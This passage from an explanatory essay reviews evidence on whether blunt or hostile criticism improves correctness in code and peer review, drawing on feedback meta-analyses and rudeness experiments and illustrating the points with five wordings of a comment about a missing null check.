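# Does blunt critique improve correctness, and how should AI reviewers word their findings?

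## What do "blunt", "harsh" and "correct" mean in a review?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. Peer review is a similar practice for papers at scientific journals. In both settings, much of what reviewers say is criticism, and people disagree about how harsh it should be. Some think harshness keeps the work correct, while others think it does more harm than good. AI systems now write review comments too, so somebody has to decide how theirs should sound.

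In *Don't Give Destructive Criticism in Code Review*, a talk for the software research series It Will Never Work in Theory, Blincoe (2022) showed a joke from Twitter that code review can be "honest or nice, pick one". The speaker in another talk, *Code Reviews: Honesty, Kindness, Inspiration: Pick Three*, calls that choice a false dichotomy. Programmers also disagree about wording. One developer on Blincoe's slides does not find "this is a hack" negative and prefers direct wording because it is easier to act on. Another wants reviewers to say when code is bad, but considerately and with the reason. A single comment could satisfy both developers.

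Scientists have had the same argument about peer review. *Re-evaluation of solutions to the problem of unprofessionalism in peer review* responds to critics who feared that "forced niceness" would let substandard papers into print. It replies that a reviewer can be professional and still reject a bad paper.

### How a review works, and who decides

Google describes its code review procedure in a book chapter. The author uploads a change with a description, and the review tool shows it line by line against the existing code. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author revises and replies until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google requires three kinds of approval, though one person can often give all three. A colleague confirms that the code does what the author claims and that others can understand it, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs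 there, and someone trained in the programming language's conventions checks the style.

On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, a proposed change is called a pull request, and each team sets its own rules. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a reviewer who selects "Request changes" blocks the change only if the team requires reviews and the reviewer has write access. The block lasts until that same reviewer approves the change. Approvals from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, do not count toward the requirement. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, review changes by email, and a small group of maintainers accepts or rejects each one.

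A maintainer can refuse the work, so the author has to deal with a maintainer's comment however it is worded. Copilot doesn't have that power, so its comments have to persuade the author.

### Four properties of a comment

When people call feedback "blunt", they may mean any of several things. A comment can be negative (it disapproves of the work) or hostile (it attacks the person). It can be more or less specific about what is wrong, where, why, and what would fix it. It can also state the fault's severity (how much it matters).

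A review comment can be negative without being hostile. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, studied incivility on the Linux kernel mailing list, which they define as features of a discussion that convey an unnecessarily disrespectful tone. Before the main study, they showed three real review emails to 22 people at a Linux conference session. Two automatic sentiment tools had scored one of the emails as negative, but half of the participants called it civil, 30% called it uncivil and the rest were unsure. Its recipient was in the room and explained that the sender was a co-worker of 20 years who was not a native English speaker. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a count of negative comments is not a count of hostile ones. For this reason, Liu (2025), in *Managing by Feedback*, a study of GitHub reviews, labels negativity and toxicity separately, so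 "This is bad code" counts as negative but not toxic.

Hostility is also separate from the quality of the criticism, though the two are related. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review* examined 1,491 sets of reviewers' comments on scientific papers. Of these, 179 (12%) contained something unprofessional, such as a remark that demeaned the author, and 611 (41%) contained an incomplete, inaccurate or unsubstantiated critique. Since 641 sets had at least one of these problems, 149 had both. Faulty criticism therefore appeared in 83% of the unprofessional reviews and 35% of the others. This fits poorly with the idea that rigour requires rudeness. It doesn't prove that rudeness makes reviewers careless, since a long review has more room for both problems. Most of the reviews with faulty criticism, 462 of the 611, contained nothing unprofessional, so politeness doesn't guarantee sound criticism.

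Similar distinctions appear in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), which reports on a language model that commented on more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers received a request for detail when a criticism was vague, a pointer to the relevant passage when they had overlooked something in the paper, and a suggested rephrasing when a remark was unprofessional.

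Stated severity gets the least attention in arguments about tone. Google's guide for reviewers recommends labeling comments by severity: "Nit" for a minor point, "Optional" for an idea the author may decline, and "FYI" for something to think about another time. The labels help authors tell required changes from suggestions. They don't reflect how strongly the reviewer feels, so a misplaced space is still a "Nit" even if the reviewer is furious about it.

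Blunt criticism judges the work negatively and directly, without softening the judgement or attacking the person. Harsh criticism insults, demeans or threatens the person, and many studies call it "toxic". Respectful criticism is negative about the work but not hostile to its author, and can be blunt or gentle. Under these definitions, blunt criticism is a kind of respectful criticism, though not everyone uses "blunt" this way.

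### One bug, five wordings

Suppose a payment page looks up a customer's saved card and reads its expiry date. If the customer has no saved card, the lookup returns null, which means "no value", and the page crashes when it tries to read the date. The author forgot the null check, a line of code that tests for this case first. A reviewer who spots the bug can report four useful facts: where it is, what triggers it, what happens as a result and how to fix it.

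| Wording | Comment | Hostile? | Facts that survive | Stated severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and specific | "This is wrong. On line 42 the card is null if the customer has none saved, and the payment page crashes. Add a null check. Fix this before merging." | No | All four | Must fix |
| Blunt and vague | "This is wrong. Fix this before merging." | No | None | Must fix |
| Hostile and specific | "This is wrong, and only an idiot would write it. On line 42 the card is null if the customer has none saved, and the payment page crashes. Add a null check. Fix this before merging." | Yes | All four | Must fix |
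| Polite and specific | "Thanks for taking this on. On line 42 the card is null if the customer has none saved, and the payment page crashes. Could you add a null check? We do need this fixed before merging." | No | All four | Must fix |
| Polite and vague | "Nice work! It might be worth another look at the card handling at some point." | No | Roughly where to look | None |

The insult in the hostile version adds seven words and no information about the bug. Removing it leaves the blunt and specific comment. The blunt and vague comment is just as direct, but the code's author has to find the problem themselves.

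The polite and vague comment leaves out the crash, the trigger, the fix and the demand that somebody make it. People who say that niceness gets bugs shipped have this kind of comment in mind, and they are right about it. But the polite and specific version includes all four, along with the thanks and the "could you". A reviewer could also ruin that version without changing its tone, by putting "Nit:" in front and dropping the last sentence. All four would still be there, but the author would have good reason to leave a broken payment page for next week.

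### Three things "correct" can mean

The claim that harshness improves correctness could be about the finding, the reviewed work or the author's later work.

A finding is correct if the fault it reports is real, and a false alarm if it is not. Some comments are neither, because they express a preference. Google tells its reviewers not to propose alternatives out of personal opinion, and to accept the author's choice when several approaches are equally valid.

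A true finding improves the reviewed work only if someone acts on it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) measures this step by checking whether the code's author changed the relevant file after an AI tool commented. This is a reasonable proxy, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't capture what the changes did to the code. For example, it would count a pointless check added just to satisfy a false alarm.

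"Correct" can also describe the code a developer writes later, after the review. Liu measures this on GitHub, partly by the share of a developer's newly submitted lines that the team accepts and keeps. Liu deliberately excludes the code under review because toxic reviews are more likely to end in rejection, which alone would make that code look worse. But acceptance reflects other reviewers' judgement, not a count of bugs.

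Whether a finding is true, whether the reviewed code improves and whether the author's later work improves are separate questions. Suppose the programmer who wrote the payment page receives the hostile and specific comment, adds the null check and quits the project. The finding was true and the code improved, but the programmer will do no later work for that team. Someone who looks only at the payment page will conclude that the harsh review worked, while someone who looks at the team a year later may conclude the opposite from equally accurate facts.

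### Reading the numbers

Most studies of tone compare two groups and usually express the gap as an effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Suppose developers who get gentle comments fix 60% of reported bugs on average, developers who get harsh ones fix 55%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. Then d = (60 − 55) / 10 = 0.5.

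The difference in height between men and women gives a sense of the scale. *Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 young men with 30 young women and found d = 0.86. At that size, a randomly chosen man has about a 72% chance of being taller than a randomly chosen woman, compared with 50% if there were no difference. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) calls these cut-offs arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides with d = 0.1 would matter a great deal.

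When toxicity is rare, a large ratio can accompany a weak association. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found that pull requests which teams did not accept were five times as likely to be toxic as accepted ones. But the strength of the association, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.061, below the usual threshold for a small effect. If 1 in 1,000 accepted pull requests is toxic and 5 in 1,000 of those not accepted are, the ratio is five, but 995 of every 1,000 pull requests that were not accepted involve no toxicity.

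A large effect may also be attributed to the wrong cause. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (2026) uses the example of bookshelves and gum disease. If people who own bookshelves have healthier gums, that doesn't show that bookshelves protect gums, because the owners may also be wealthier. Code review has a similar problem because careless code attracts angry reviewers. If developers who were insulted in March write poor code in April, the insults may be the cause, or those developers may have been writing poor code all along.

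When reviewers are assigned at random, the people who get harsh reviewers and the people who don't will on average be alike in skill, workload and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Liu found 3,457 GitHub teams that use scripts to assign reviewers without regard to who wrote the code, and estimated the effect of feedback using the reviewers' usual tone, judged from their comments to other people. This doesn't isolate tone perfectly, because reviewers who insult people may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

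Without random assignment, researchers have to adjust for the differences they recorded, and the adjustment can reverse the result. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares AI review tools by how often developers act on their comments. In the raw figures, Copilot was slightly worse than the other tools, at −0.015. But teams choose their own tools, and Copilot is disproportionately used in projects with a single developer or little activity. After adjustment for such differences, its effect was +0.012. Both numbers are close to zero, so the adjustment hardly changes the ranking of tools, but the raw figure alone would mislead a reader about the direction of the effect.

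### "Constructive" has more than one definition

The psychologist Robert Baron defined destructive criticism as negative feedback that is both inconsiderate and nonspecific, and constructive criticism as negative feedback that is considerate and offers specific improvements. *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues, 2022) uses his definitions in its survey of developers. The two kinds differ in both tone and detail, so comparing them can't show which one caused the harm. The definitions also don't cover the hostile but specific comment about the payment page, or the blunt and vague one.

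Liu uses "constructive" for feedback that is specific and actionable, whatever its tone. By that definition, the hostile and specific comment is constructive, even with its insult. Wurzel Goncalves, Goncalves and Bacchelli, in *Constructive Code Review*, apply the word to the outcome of a conflict, so a conflict can be constructive even if every comment in it was rude. In their survey of 154 developers, 24% reported that conflicts in code review had more positive than negative outcomes.

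## When does feedback improve work, and when does it make it worse?

Code review comments, exam grades, a coach's corrections and annual appraisals are all what psychologists call feedback interventions, in which someone gives a person information about how well they did a task. Psychologists have studied such feedback for more than a century, and for most of that time the usual view was that it nearly always helps.

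The psychologist Edward Thorndike supplied a theory for this view in the early 20th century. Under his "law of effect", praise rewards correct behaviour and criticism punishes incorrect behaviour, so both should improve performance. In 1956 a widely cited review by Ammons agreed that feedback increases both learning and motivation. *Feedback Interventions* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998) describes weaknesses in some of the support for this conclusion. Ammons treated the fact that people often like feedback as evidence that it improves their performance, but wanting to hear about one's work is different from wanting to do it better. Ammons also left out a conflicting result. A machine that immediately told students whether their exam answers were right usually helped, but it made them worse at learning Russian vocabulary.

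The same confusion can arise in code review, since a developer can enjoy a review that does nothing for the code.

### More than a third of the comparisons showed harm

In their meta-analysis *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 comparisons from earlier studies between people who received feedback and people who did not, with 23,663 observations in all. On average, feedback improved performance by d = 0.41, which means that a randomly chosen person who got feedback has about a 61% chance of outperforming one who didn't. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who got feedback did worse.

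Kluger and DeNisi found that luck could not account for the pattern of negative results, although small experiments are noisy enough to produce some even if feedback always helped a little. If the effects followed a bell curve around the average of 0.41, with a third of them below zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the average. A reviewer who knows the average can therefore predict very little about what a particular comment will do.

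Whether the feedback was positive or negative didn't explain the harm either. Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that, on average, news of failure affected performance differently from news of success. If criticism were harmful in itself, negative feedback should have had worse effects, and if people needed criticism to improve, it should have had better ones. But "negative" here means only that the feedback reported a failure, as "This is wrong" does. We can't infer from this result how insults such as "only an idiot would write it" affect performance.

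### Where a comment directs attention

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain this. In their theory, people compare feedback with a goal or standard, and a gap between the two moves them to act. A programmer who wants the payment page to work, and learns that it crashes, will usually try to fix it. But attention is limited, so people act only on the gaps they are thinking about, and feedback affects what they do by changing what they think about.

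The theory divides what a person can attend to into three levels. The lowest is the details of how to do the task, the middle is the task as a whole, including how hard to work at it, and the highest is concerns beyond the task, such as the person's view of their own ability. Kluger and DeNisi predicted that feedback would help less as it drew attention away from the task and toward the self, and their meta-analysis supported the prediction.

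The hostile comment about the payment page draws the programmer's attention to every level. "On line 42 the card is null" points to a detail, "Fix this before merging" to the task, and "Only an idiot would write it" to the programmer themselves. The programmer now has two gaps to close, one between the code and a working page, and another between "idiot" and the competent person they thought they were. They can close the second by arguing with the reviewer, which leaves the page broken. Kluger and DeNisi argue that thinking about oneself should hurt performance because it uses up mental capacity that the task needs and stirs up emotions that interfere with the work.

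Praise can have the same problem. In their meta-analysis, Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback containing praise and feedback containing destructive criticism both helped performance less than feedback that didn't direct attention to the self. "You're a brilliant programmer" and "you're an idiot" are both comments about the programmer rather than the code. A reviewer following the theory would cut the insult without replacing it with a compliment.

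The theory allows that harsh feedback may improve performance on simple tasks. People often do easy tasks better, and hard tasks worse, when someone is watching them, and Kluger and DeNisi suggest that feedback which makes people think about themselves works similarly. An insult might conceivably speed up a programmer who is renaming variables, but it would probably not help one who is debugging an unfamiliar program. In the meta-analysis, feedback helped more when the task was simpler or more familiar, and Kluger and DeNisi note the irony that the people who probably need feedback most benefit least from it. They also admit that they have no good theory of tasks, and cannot say which features make feedback work differently for a tennis player and a manager.

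### When negative feedback works better

An average difference of zero between positive and negative feedback could hide large differences that cancel out. Kluger and DeNisi think something like this happens, because feedback causes two reactions at once. People become more aroused and think more about the task as their result gets further from the standard in either direction. Better results also make them feel more pleasant, and their thoughts wander more to other things. Pleasant feelings may help with creative work, while arousal may impair performance. Kluger and DeNisi offered this as an initial explanation that needed testing.

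A later experiment by Van Dijk and Kluger fits the idea. CEBMa's *Rapid Evidence Assessment of the research literature on the effect of feedback* (2019), a review of workplace studies, reports that positive feedback raised motivation and performance on creative tasks compared with negative feedback, while negative feedback did better on tasks that call for vigilance and attention to detail. Checking code for null values is much closer to the second kind of task. This is probably the best evidence in the feedback literature for focusing reviews on faults, though again it concerns negative feedback, not insults.

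Other workplace evidence favours positive feedback. CEBMa cites randomized studies in which employees given feedback only on their strengths and accomplishments performed better four months later than employees given traditional feedback. It also cites a weaker, longitudinal study in which people who received a negative appraisal thought the process less fair, and still thought so six months later. People respond better to feedback when they think the procedure behind it was fair, largely regardless of the verdict. This evidence doesn't help a reviewer who has found a crash, because feedback only on the programmer's strengths would leave the crash out.

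Kluger and DeNisi advise combining feedback with goals that people have already set, because this keeps attention on the task. For example, if a team has agreed that the payment page must work for customers with no saved card, a reviewer can compare the code with that rule without commenting on the programmer's intelligence. CEBMa adds that when the work is complex or people are still acquiring the skill, goals about learning tend to work better than goals about results, so feedback in those cases should address how the person approaches the work.

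### How much the feedback tells people

*Feedback Interventions* is mostly about motivation and sets aside how people learn from the information in a comment. The most useful source on that is *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), which pooled 994 effects from 435 studies of feedback in education, with more than 61,000 participants. The average effect was d = 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48. Some of the extreme values were hard to believe, such as an effect of 11.98, about 25 times the corrected average, which an earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward had attributed to one small experiment.

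Wisniewski and colleagues also sorted part of the evidence by how much information the feedback contained. The table's last column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Kind of feedback | What the learner gets | Effects pooled | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence, with very little information | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
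| Corrective | Whether the answer is right or wrong, and the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | The same, plus help with managing one's own attention, emotions or motivation while learning | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

The most informative feedback had about four times the effect of reward or punishment. Wisniewski and colleagues suggest that students gain most when they learn what they got wrong, why, and how to avoid it next time. In the payment page example, "Add a null check" is corrective feedback. A more informative comment would add that the programmer tested the page only with an account that had a saved card, and that testing it with a new account would catch this kind of bug. An insult with no explanation is close to punishment.

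The information in feedback also seems to matter for motivation. Feedback had a smaller average effect on motivation (0.33) than on cognitive outcomes such as test scores (0.51), and 21% of its effects on motivation were negative. Of the interventions behind those negative effects, 86% were rewards or punishments that gave little information.

The figure of 0.99 is probably too high. Journal articles reported larger effects (0.49) than dissertations (0.36), and the journal results had the lopsided pattern that arises when researchers publish successes but not failures. Studies that only tested the same students before and after feedback found larger effects (0.63) than studies with a control group (0.42), probably because students also improve for other reasons. The three rows of the table also come from different experiments, with different students and tasks, so the gap between rows may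 partly reflect those differences rather than how informative the feedback was.

Wisniewski and colleagues obtained the original data from Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis and included its education studies, so their analysis is not an independent check on it. Much of the other evidence is also old, with a median publication year of 1985.

Randomized workplace studies give some separate support for detailed feedback. According to CEBMa, detailed and specific feedback led to larger improvements, but more frequent feedback did not always help, and in one field experiment employees did best with detailed feedback about once a month. Detail usually helps, but there is no reliable rule about how much to give. Kluger and DeNisi point out that some of the older data conflict with the idea that more specific feedback is always better, and also with the idea that a moderate amount of detail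 is best.

*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) pooled studies of learners and found no statistically significant difference in performance between those who received AI feedback and those who received human feedback (g = 0.25, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60). Hedges' g is nearly the same as d, with a correction for small samples. How people perceived the feedback did not differ significantly either (−0.20, confidence interval −0.67 to 0.27). The paper concludes that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback. That caution is warranted because intervals this wide include both no difference and a medium-sized difference.

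### Negative feedback and the wish to carry on

A developer can fix a bug and still lose interest in the project. Psychologists call interest in a task for its own sake "intrinsic motivation." They usually measure it by asking people how much they enjoyed the task or by seeing whether they continue when they don't have to. Intrinsic motivation matters a lot in open-source software, where many contributors are volunteers.

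*A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) combined 78 studies. In all of them, experimenters told randomly chosen participants that they had done badly, regardless of how they had actually done. This solves the problem of careless code attracting angry reviewers, because the quality of the work can't influence the feedback.

Negative feedback made no significant difference to intrinsic motivation compared with neutral feedback or none (g = −0.06, confidence interval −0.26 to 0.15), but it lowered motivation by 0.36 compared with positive feedback. Part of that gap probably comes from positive feedback raising motivation, since *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) found that it increased both the time people freely spent on a task (d = 0.33) and their reported interest in it (d = 0.31).

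Criticism may reduce motivation. Only three of the studies comparing negative feedback with neutral or no feedback measured motivation both before and after the feedback. In those, motivation fell by about 0.4 among people who received negative feedback and didn't change significantly among the others. Negative feedback also made people feel about one standard deviation less competent than positive feedback did. Published studies found a more favorable effect of negative feedback on motivation, relative to neutral or no feedback, than unpublished studies did (0.23 versus −0.24).

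Praise makes people more willing to continue, but in Kluger and DeNisi's data, feedback that included praise improved performance less than feedback without it. These findings are compatible because a contributor can be happy to stay and still repeat the same mistake. Research on praise in actual code review is more relevant than either finding because it measures what developers do next.

Fong and colleagues also looked for features that make negative feedback less discouraging. They report three: instructions on how to improve, comparison with an objective standard instead of with other people, and delivery in person. When negative feedback is compared with neutral or no feedback, the evidence for the first two depends on the statistical model. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. Under that model, negative feedback with instructions raised motivation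 by 0.30. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary from study to study, which suits such varied experiments better. Under that model, the figure was 0.07, no kind of content differed significantly from the rest, and the advantage of an objective standard disappeared.

In-person delivery made a difference under both models. Under random effects, negative feedback given face to face had almost no effect on motivation (0.01), while negative feedback on paper, on a screen or in a recording lowered it by 0.49. Fong and colleagues had expected the reverse, reasoning that criticism is more embarrassing with a witness. The estimate for indirect delivery comes from only eight samples, so it could easily change. But nearly all code review happens in writing, and the finding gives some reason to think that a written "this is wrong" discourages people more than the same words said in person.

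### Wise feedback

Some psychologists have tried to make criticism easier to accept without toning it down. In "wise feedback", a method associated with Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) and Yeager and colleagues (2014), the critic tells the person that the standards are high and that they can meet them. For the payment page, a comment in this style might begin, "We hold payment code to a very high standard, and I'm asking for changes because I know you can meet it." The same four facts about the bug would follow, unchanged.

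People who belong to a group stereotyped as less able may reasonably wonder whether a critic is judging their work or their group. The statement about standards is meant to give them another explanation for the criticism, and the assurance is meant to show them that the critic hasn't given up on them. Fong and colleagues describe the usual comparison as "unbuffered" feedback, which gives some direction for improvement but leaves out the standards and the assurance. With that comparison, the design is one of the few in the area that come close to testing the framing of criticism separately from its content.

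Fong and colleagues cite Yeager and colleagues' work as evidence that wise feedback is highly motivating, but their own comparison of negative feedback with neutral or no feedback doesn't estimate the effect of wise feedback separately. They class it as a relative of "autonomy-supportive" feedback, which uses phrases like "you might consider" instead of "you must". The random-effects estimate for autonomy-supportive feedback was −0.43, which suggests lower motivation, but the estimate rests on five samples and its interval runs from −1.05 to 0.18. That is too little evidence to recommend the gentler phrasing or to rule it out.

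Feedback intervention theory doesn't settle the matter either. A statement of standards should direct attention to the task, which ought to help, but "I know you can meet it" is about the person and so might have the same effect as other praise. The assurance also has to be believable. A colleague who has read a programmer's code for two years can say it honestly, but an AI reviewer that has seen only the current pull request has little basis for it.

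### Tone and content usually change together

Very few of these experiments change the tone of a comment while keeping its content the same. In a 1989 experiment by Anderson and Rodin, which Fong and colleagues discuss, people who received mild negative feedback stayed more motivated than people who received harsh negative feedback or none. But the mild feedback also gave participants better news, telling them that they had scored slightly above the 50th percentile, so the result can't be attributed to tone alone.

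Baron's definition of destructive criticism also mixes tone with detail, as does the definition of instructional feedback that Fong and colleagues take from him, which requires both specific directions and sensitivity about blame. Fong and colleagues recorded whether feedback contained excessively unfriendly language, but this was not among the eight factors they tested in the comparison with neutral or no feedback. Wisniewski and colleagues classified feedback by the information it contained, not by its tone. CEBMa reports that feedback works less well when people feel that it threatens their self-esteem. Rudeness can do that, but so can a courteous message that their work has failed.

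To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter would have to add the insult to half the copies of the blunt, specific comment about the payment page and hand the copies out at random. Every programmer would then know the line, the trigger, the crash and the fix, so any difference between the two groups' work would come from the seven extra words. Experiments on rudeness come closer to this design, though most involve tasks other than programming.

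## Do rudeness and anger change how well people perform?

In *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (1988), Robert Baron gave 83 undergraduates either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. Among other things, the destructive criticism blamed a poor result on the student's own failings. One destructive message said that "the whole thing needs to be fixed" and suggested that the student hadn't tried or lacked talent. Students who got destructive criticism reported more anger and tension, and thought they would be more likely to resist the critic in future disagreements.

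In another experiment, Baron gave 106 undergraduates destructive criticism, constructive criticism or no feedback on a first task. Those who got destructive criticism set themselves lower goals on two further tasks and felt less capable of doing them. In a later online experiment with 93 students, destructive feedback also lowered students' confidence in their abilities, however well they had done. Lower goals and less confidence could make later work worse, but neither measures how good that work is.

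Employees also think that this kind of criticism does damage. Baron asked 108 people at a food-processing company to rate 14 possible causes of conflict at work, and they rated poor use of criticism above competition for resources and disputes over who was in charge of what. In *When Feedback Crosses the Line*, Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues (2026) studied 402 full-time US employees and report that destructive criticism often leads to worse performance and lasting emotional harm. Employees' own accounts are weak evidence about performance, though, because someone who resents a critic has a reason to blame the critic for later problems.

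Baron's two kinds of criticism differ in more than tone. To isolate the effect of hostility, other researchers have used rude remarks unrelated to the task.

### An insult before a puzzle

Porath and Erez (2007), in *Does Rudeness Really Matter?*, ran three experiments with 278 students in total. They randomly assigned each student to a rude or a neutral version of the same event. Each student then had ten minutes to solve ten anagrams and five minutes to list uses for a brick, a common test of creativity.

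In one experiment, the experimenter turned away a latecomer and then either said nothing more or complained that undergraduates at that university were unprofessional and always late. In another, students went to the wrong room because they had missed a small sign on the door. The professor inside, who was working with the experimenters, either gave them directions or first said "Can't you read?" and complained about the interruption. In the last experiment, students only imagined that one of these scenes had happened to them and wrote a short story about it.

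| Who was rude | Anagrams solved (neutral / rude) | Brick uses listed (neutral / rude) | d for anagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter, about students in general | 5.0 / 3.8 | 11.8 / 8.5 | 0.6 |
| A professor, to the student | 5.2 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Either of them, in the student's imagination | 6.0 / 4.5 | 10.5 / 8.4 | 0.7 |

The effect sizes in the last column are calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper. They are medium to large, with students who met with rudeness solving between 25% and 38% fewer anagrams. Judges who didn't know which students had met with rudeness also rated those students' uses for the brick as less creative.

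Rudeness also made the students less helpful, even to someone who had done nothing wrong. After they had met the professor, a different, polite experimenter dropped ten books on the floor. About 73% of the students who had got plain directions helped pick them up, compared with 24% of those the professor had insulted.

The professor experiment almost isolates the effect of an insult, since both groups learned where to go. However, only the rude professor mentioned the sign, so the rude version added a criticism as well as an insult. A courteous "there's a sign on the door" might have bothered the students a little too. Porath and Erez also measured only what happened within the hour, and say they don't know how long the effects last.

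*Overlooked but not untouched* (2009), a later paper by the same researchers, found similar effects on students who saw someone else treated rudely. According to an article from the British Psychological Society, these witnesses solved fewer anagrams and thought of fewer uses for a brick, and their ideas were more aggressive. Code review on a public project has many witnesses, so an insult there could affect people other than its target.

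### An insult before an emergency

Riskin, Erez and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, tested how rudeness affects professionals doing their own job. They put 72 staff from neonatal intensive care units in four Israeli hospitals into 24 teams of one doctor and two nurses. Each team treated a mannequin representing a premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease. During the simulation, the baby got worse because a leaking line had let fluid build up around the heart. The team had to diagnose this and drain the fluid.

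The teams heard recorded messages, but believed that the head of an American intensive care unit was watching them by webcam. Thirteen randomly chosen teams heard the speaker say he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel", and later that staff like those he had seen there "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other 11 heard neutral messages. Three experienced clinicians, who didn't know which messages a team had heard, then watched the videos and scored each person from 1 to 5.

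Staff who heard the rude messages scored 2.65 on diagnosis, compared with 3.18 for the others, and 2.77 on carrying out procedures, compared with 3.26. Both gaps are about d = 0.7. The two groups were about equally good at suspecting an infection (3.06 and 3.13), but those who heard the rude messages were much worse at recognising the fluid around the heart (2.15 and 3.18). This is the most relevant result in the rudeness literature to the claim that harshness keeps work correct, because diagnosis, like finding a bug, has a right answer.

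The evidence is weaker than a sample of 72 people would normally provide. Riskin and colleagues randomly assigned whole teams, but their main comparisons treat the 72 people as if each had been assigned separately. If one doctor misses the diagnosis, the two nurses on that team will probably do worse too, so the trial has between 24 and 72 independent observations. They also used one-tailed tests, which test only for harm and make it easier to reach statistical significance.

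The paper's discussion section wrongly attributes 52% of the variation in diagnostic performance to rudeness, and compares this with the 23% of variation in doctors' performance that an earlier analysis attributed to chronic sleep loss. The 52% comes from a model that also includes how well team members shared information and sought help. Rudeness alone accounted for 10% of the variation in diagnosis and 11% in procedures. That is still a lot for two short messages from a stranger, but it doesn't show that rudeness harms performance more than chronic sleep loss does.

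GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, asks whether the rudeness or something else in the expert's remarks did the harm. Riskin and colleagues wrote the script to avoid any mention of the team's own performance. But a team that had just heard an expert dismiss its country's medicine could reasonably conclude that he expected the team to fail. Polite doubt from the same expert might also have unsettled the team, but the trial didn't test this.

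In a 2017 follow-up by Riskin and colleagues, summarised by the medical digest JournalFeed, some participants first played a computer game meant to make mildly angry faces seem less threatening. This prevented most of the harm. Writing about the incident afterwards didn't improve teamwork. *Rudeness and Team Performance*, by Gale, Erez and colleagues, reports five more studies in which rudeness harmed teams. The effect has appeared repeatedly, among both students and medical staff, but Amir Erez is an author of all these papers. An independent replication would be stronger evidence than another from the same group.

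### How an insult could get in the way

Porath and Erez considered three explanations for their results. The insulted students might have been in a bad mood, taking revenge by not trying, or distracted.

Neither mood nor a desire for revenge explained the lower scores. In the experiment with the latecomer, students who heard the insult felt somewhat worse, but this didn't account for how they did on the tasks. In the other two experiments, rudeness made no significant difference to mood. The students whom the professor insulted reported more desire for revenge, but that didn't account for their scores either.

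Distraction was a better explanation. In the experiment with imagined rudeness, students began by memorising 15 pairs of words. At the end, those who had imagined a neutral scene could complete 13.1 pairs on average, compared with 11.0 for those who had imagined a rude one. Once Porath and Erez adjusted for this difference in memory, rudeness no longer had a significant effect on any of the tasks.

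Their explanation is that rudeness takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind while using it. Someone solving an anagram has to keep several arrangements of letters in mind, and has less room for the letters while also wondering why a professor shouted at them. This can happen even if they aren't upset, because working out that the professor must be under a lot of stress also takes attention. Tracing a missing card through a payment program uses working memory in a similar way, so an insult could interfere with the work the reviewer wants done.

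However, the memory test came last, so a student who had stopped trying would have done badly at both the anagrams and the word pairs, producing much the same results. In the witness experiments, bad mood did account for the effect, which further complicates the explanation. The evidence that rudeness lowered performance is clearer than the reason for it.

Riskin and colleagues also found that insulted teams shared less information and seemed less comfortable asking each other for help. Teams that shared less tended to diagnose worse, and teams that asked for less help tended to perform procedures worse. This is plausible because one person's observation may be what another needs to reach a diagnosis, and a nurse who is struggling with a tube can ask for help. But the same judges scored both teamwork and medical performance from the same videos, so a good impression of someone's medical skill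 may have raised their teamwork score. If the effect is real, it matters for code review because the author often needs to ask the reviewer what a comment means.

### Angry coaches and angry leaders

The strongest evidence for harshness comes from basketball. In *Leadership in the Locker Room*, Staw, DeCelles and de Goey (2019) collected recordings of 304 half-time talks by the coaches of 23 high school and college teams. Research assistants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much unpleasant emotion, such as anger, frustration or disappointment, each coach expressed. Staw and colleagues then compared these ratings with how many more points the team scored than its opponents in the second half, adjusting for the half-time score and both teams' records.

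Teams played better in the second half after more unpleasant halftime talks from their coach, up to a point, but worse after the most unpleasant ones. They also tended to play worse after more pleasant talks. Staw and colleagues suggest that players take moderate displeasure as a sign that they need to improve, while extreme displeasure makes them think about the coach instead of the game.

It's hard to say how unpleasant a talk can get before performance starts to fall, so a coach couldn't use these results to decide how angry to be. Staw and colleagues calculate that performance peaked at 4.11 on the five-point scale. The average talk scored only 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.58, so a talk at the peak would be almost four standard deviations more unpleasant than average. Yet their slope estimates had performance rising at one standard deviation below the average and falling at one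 above, which would put the peak somewhere between 1.3 and 2.5. Neither slope was statistically significant, although another test found a significant rise followed by a significant fall.

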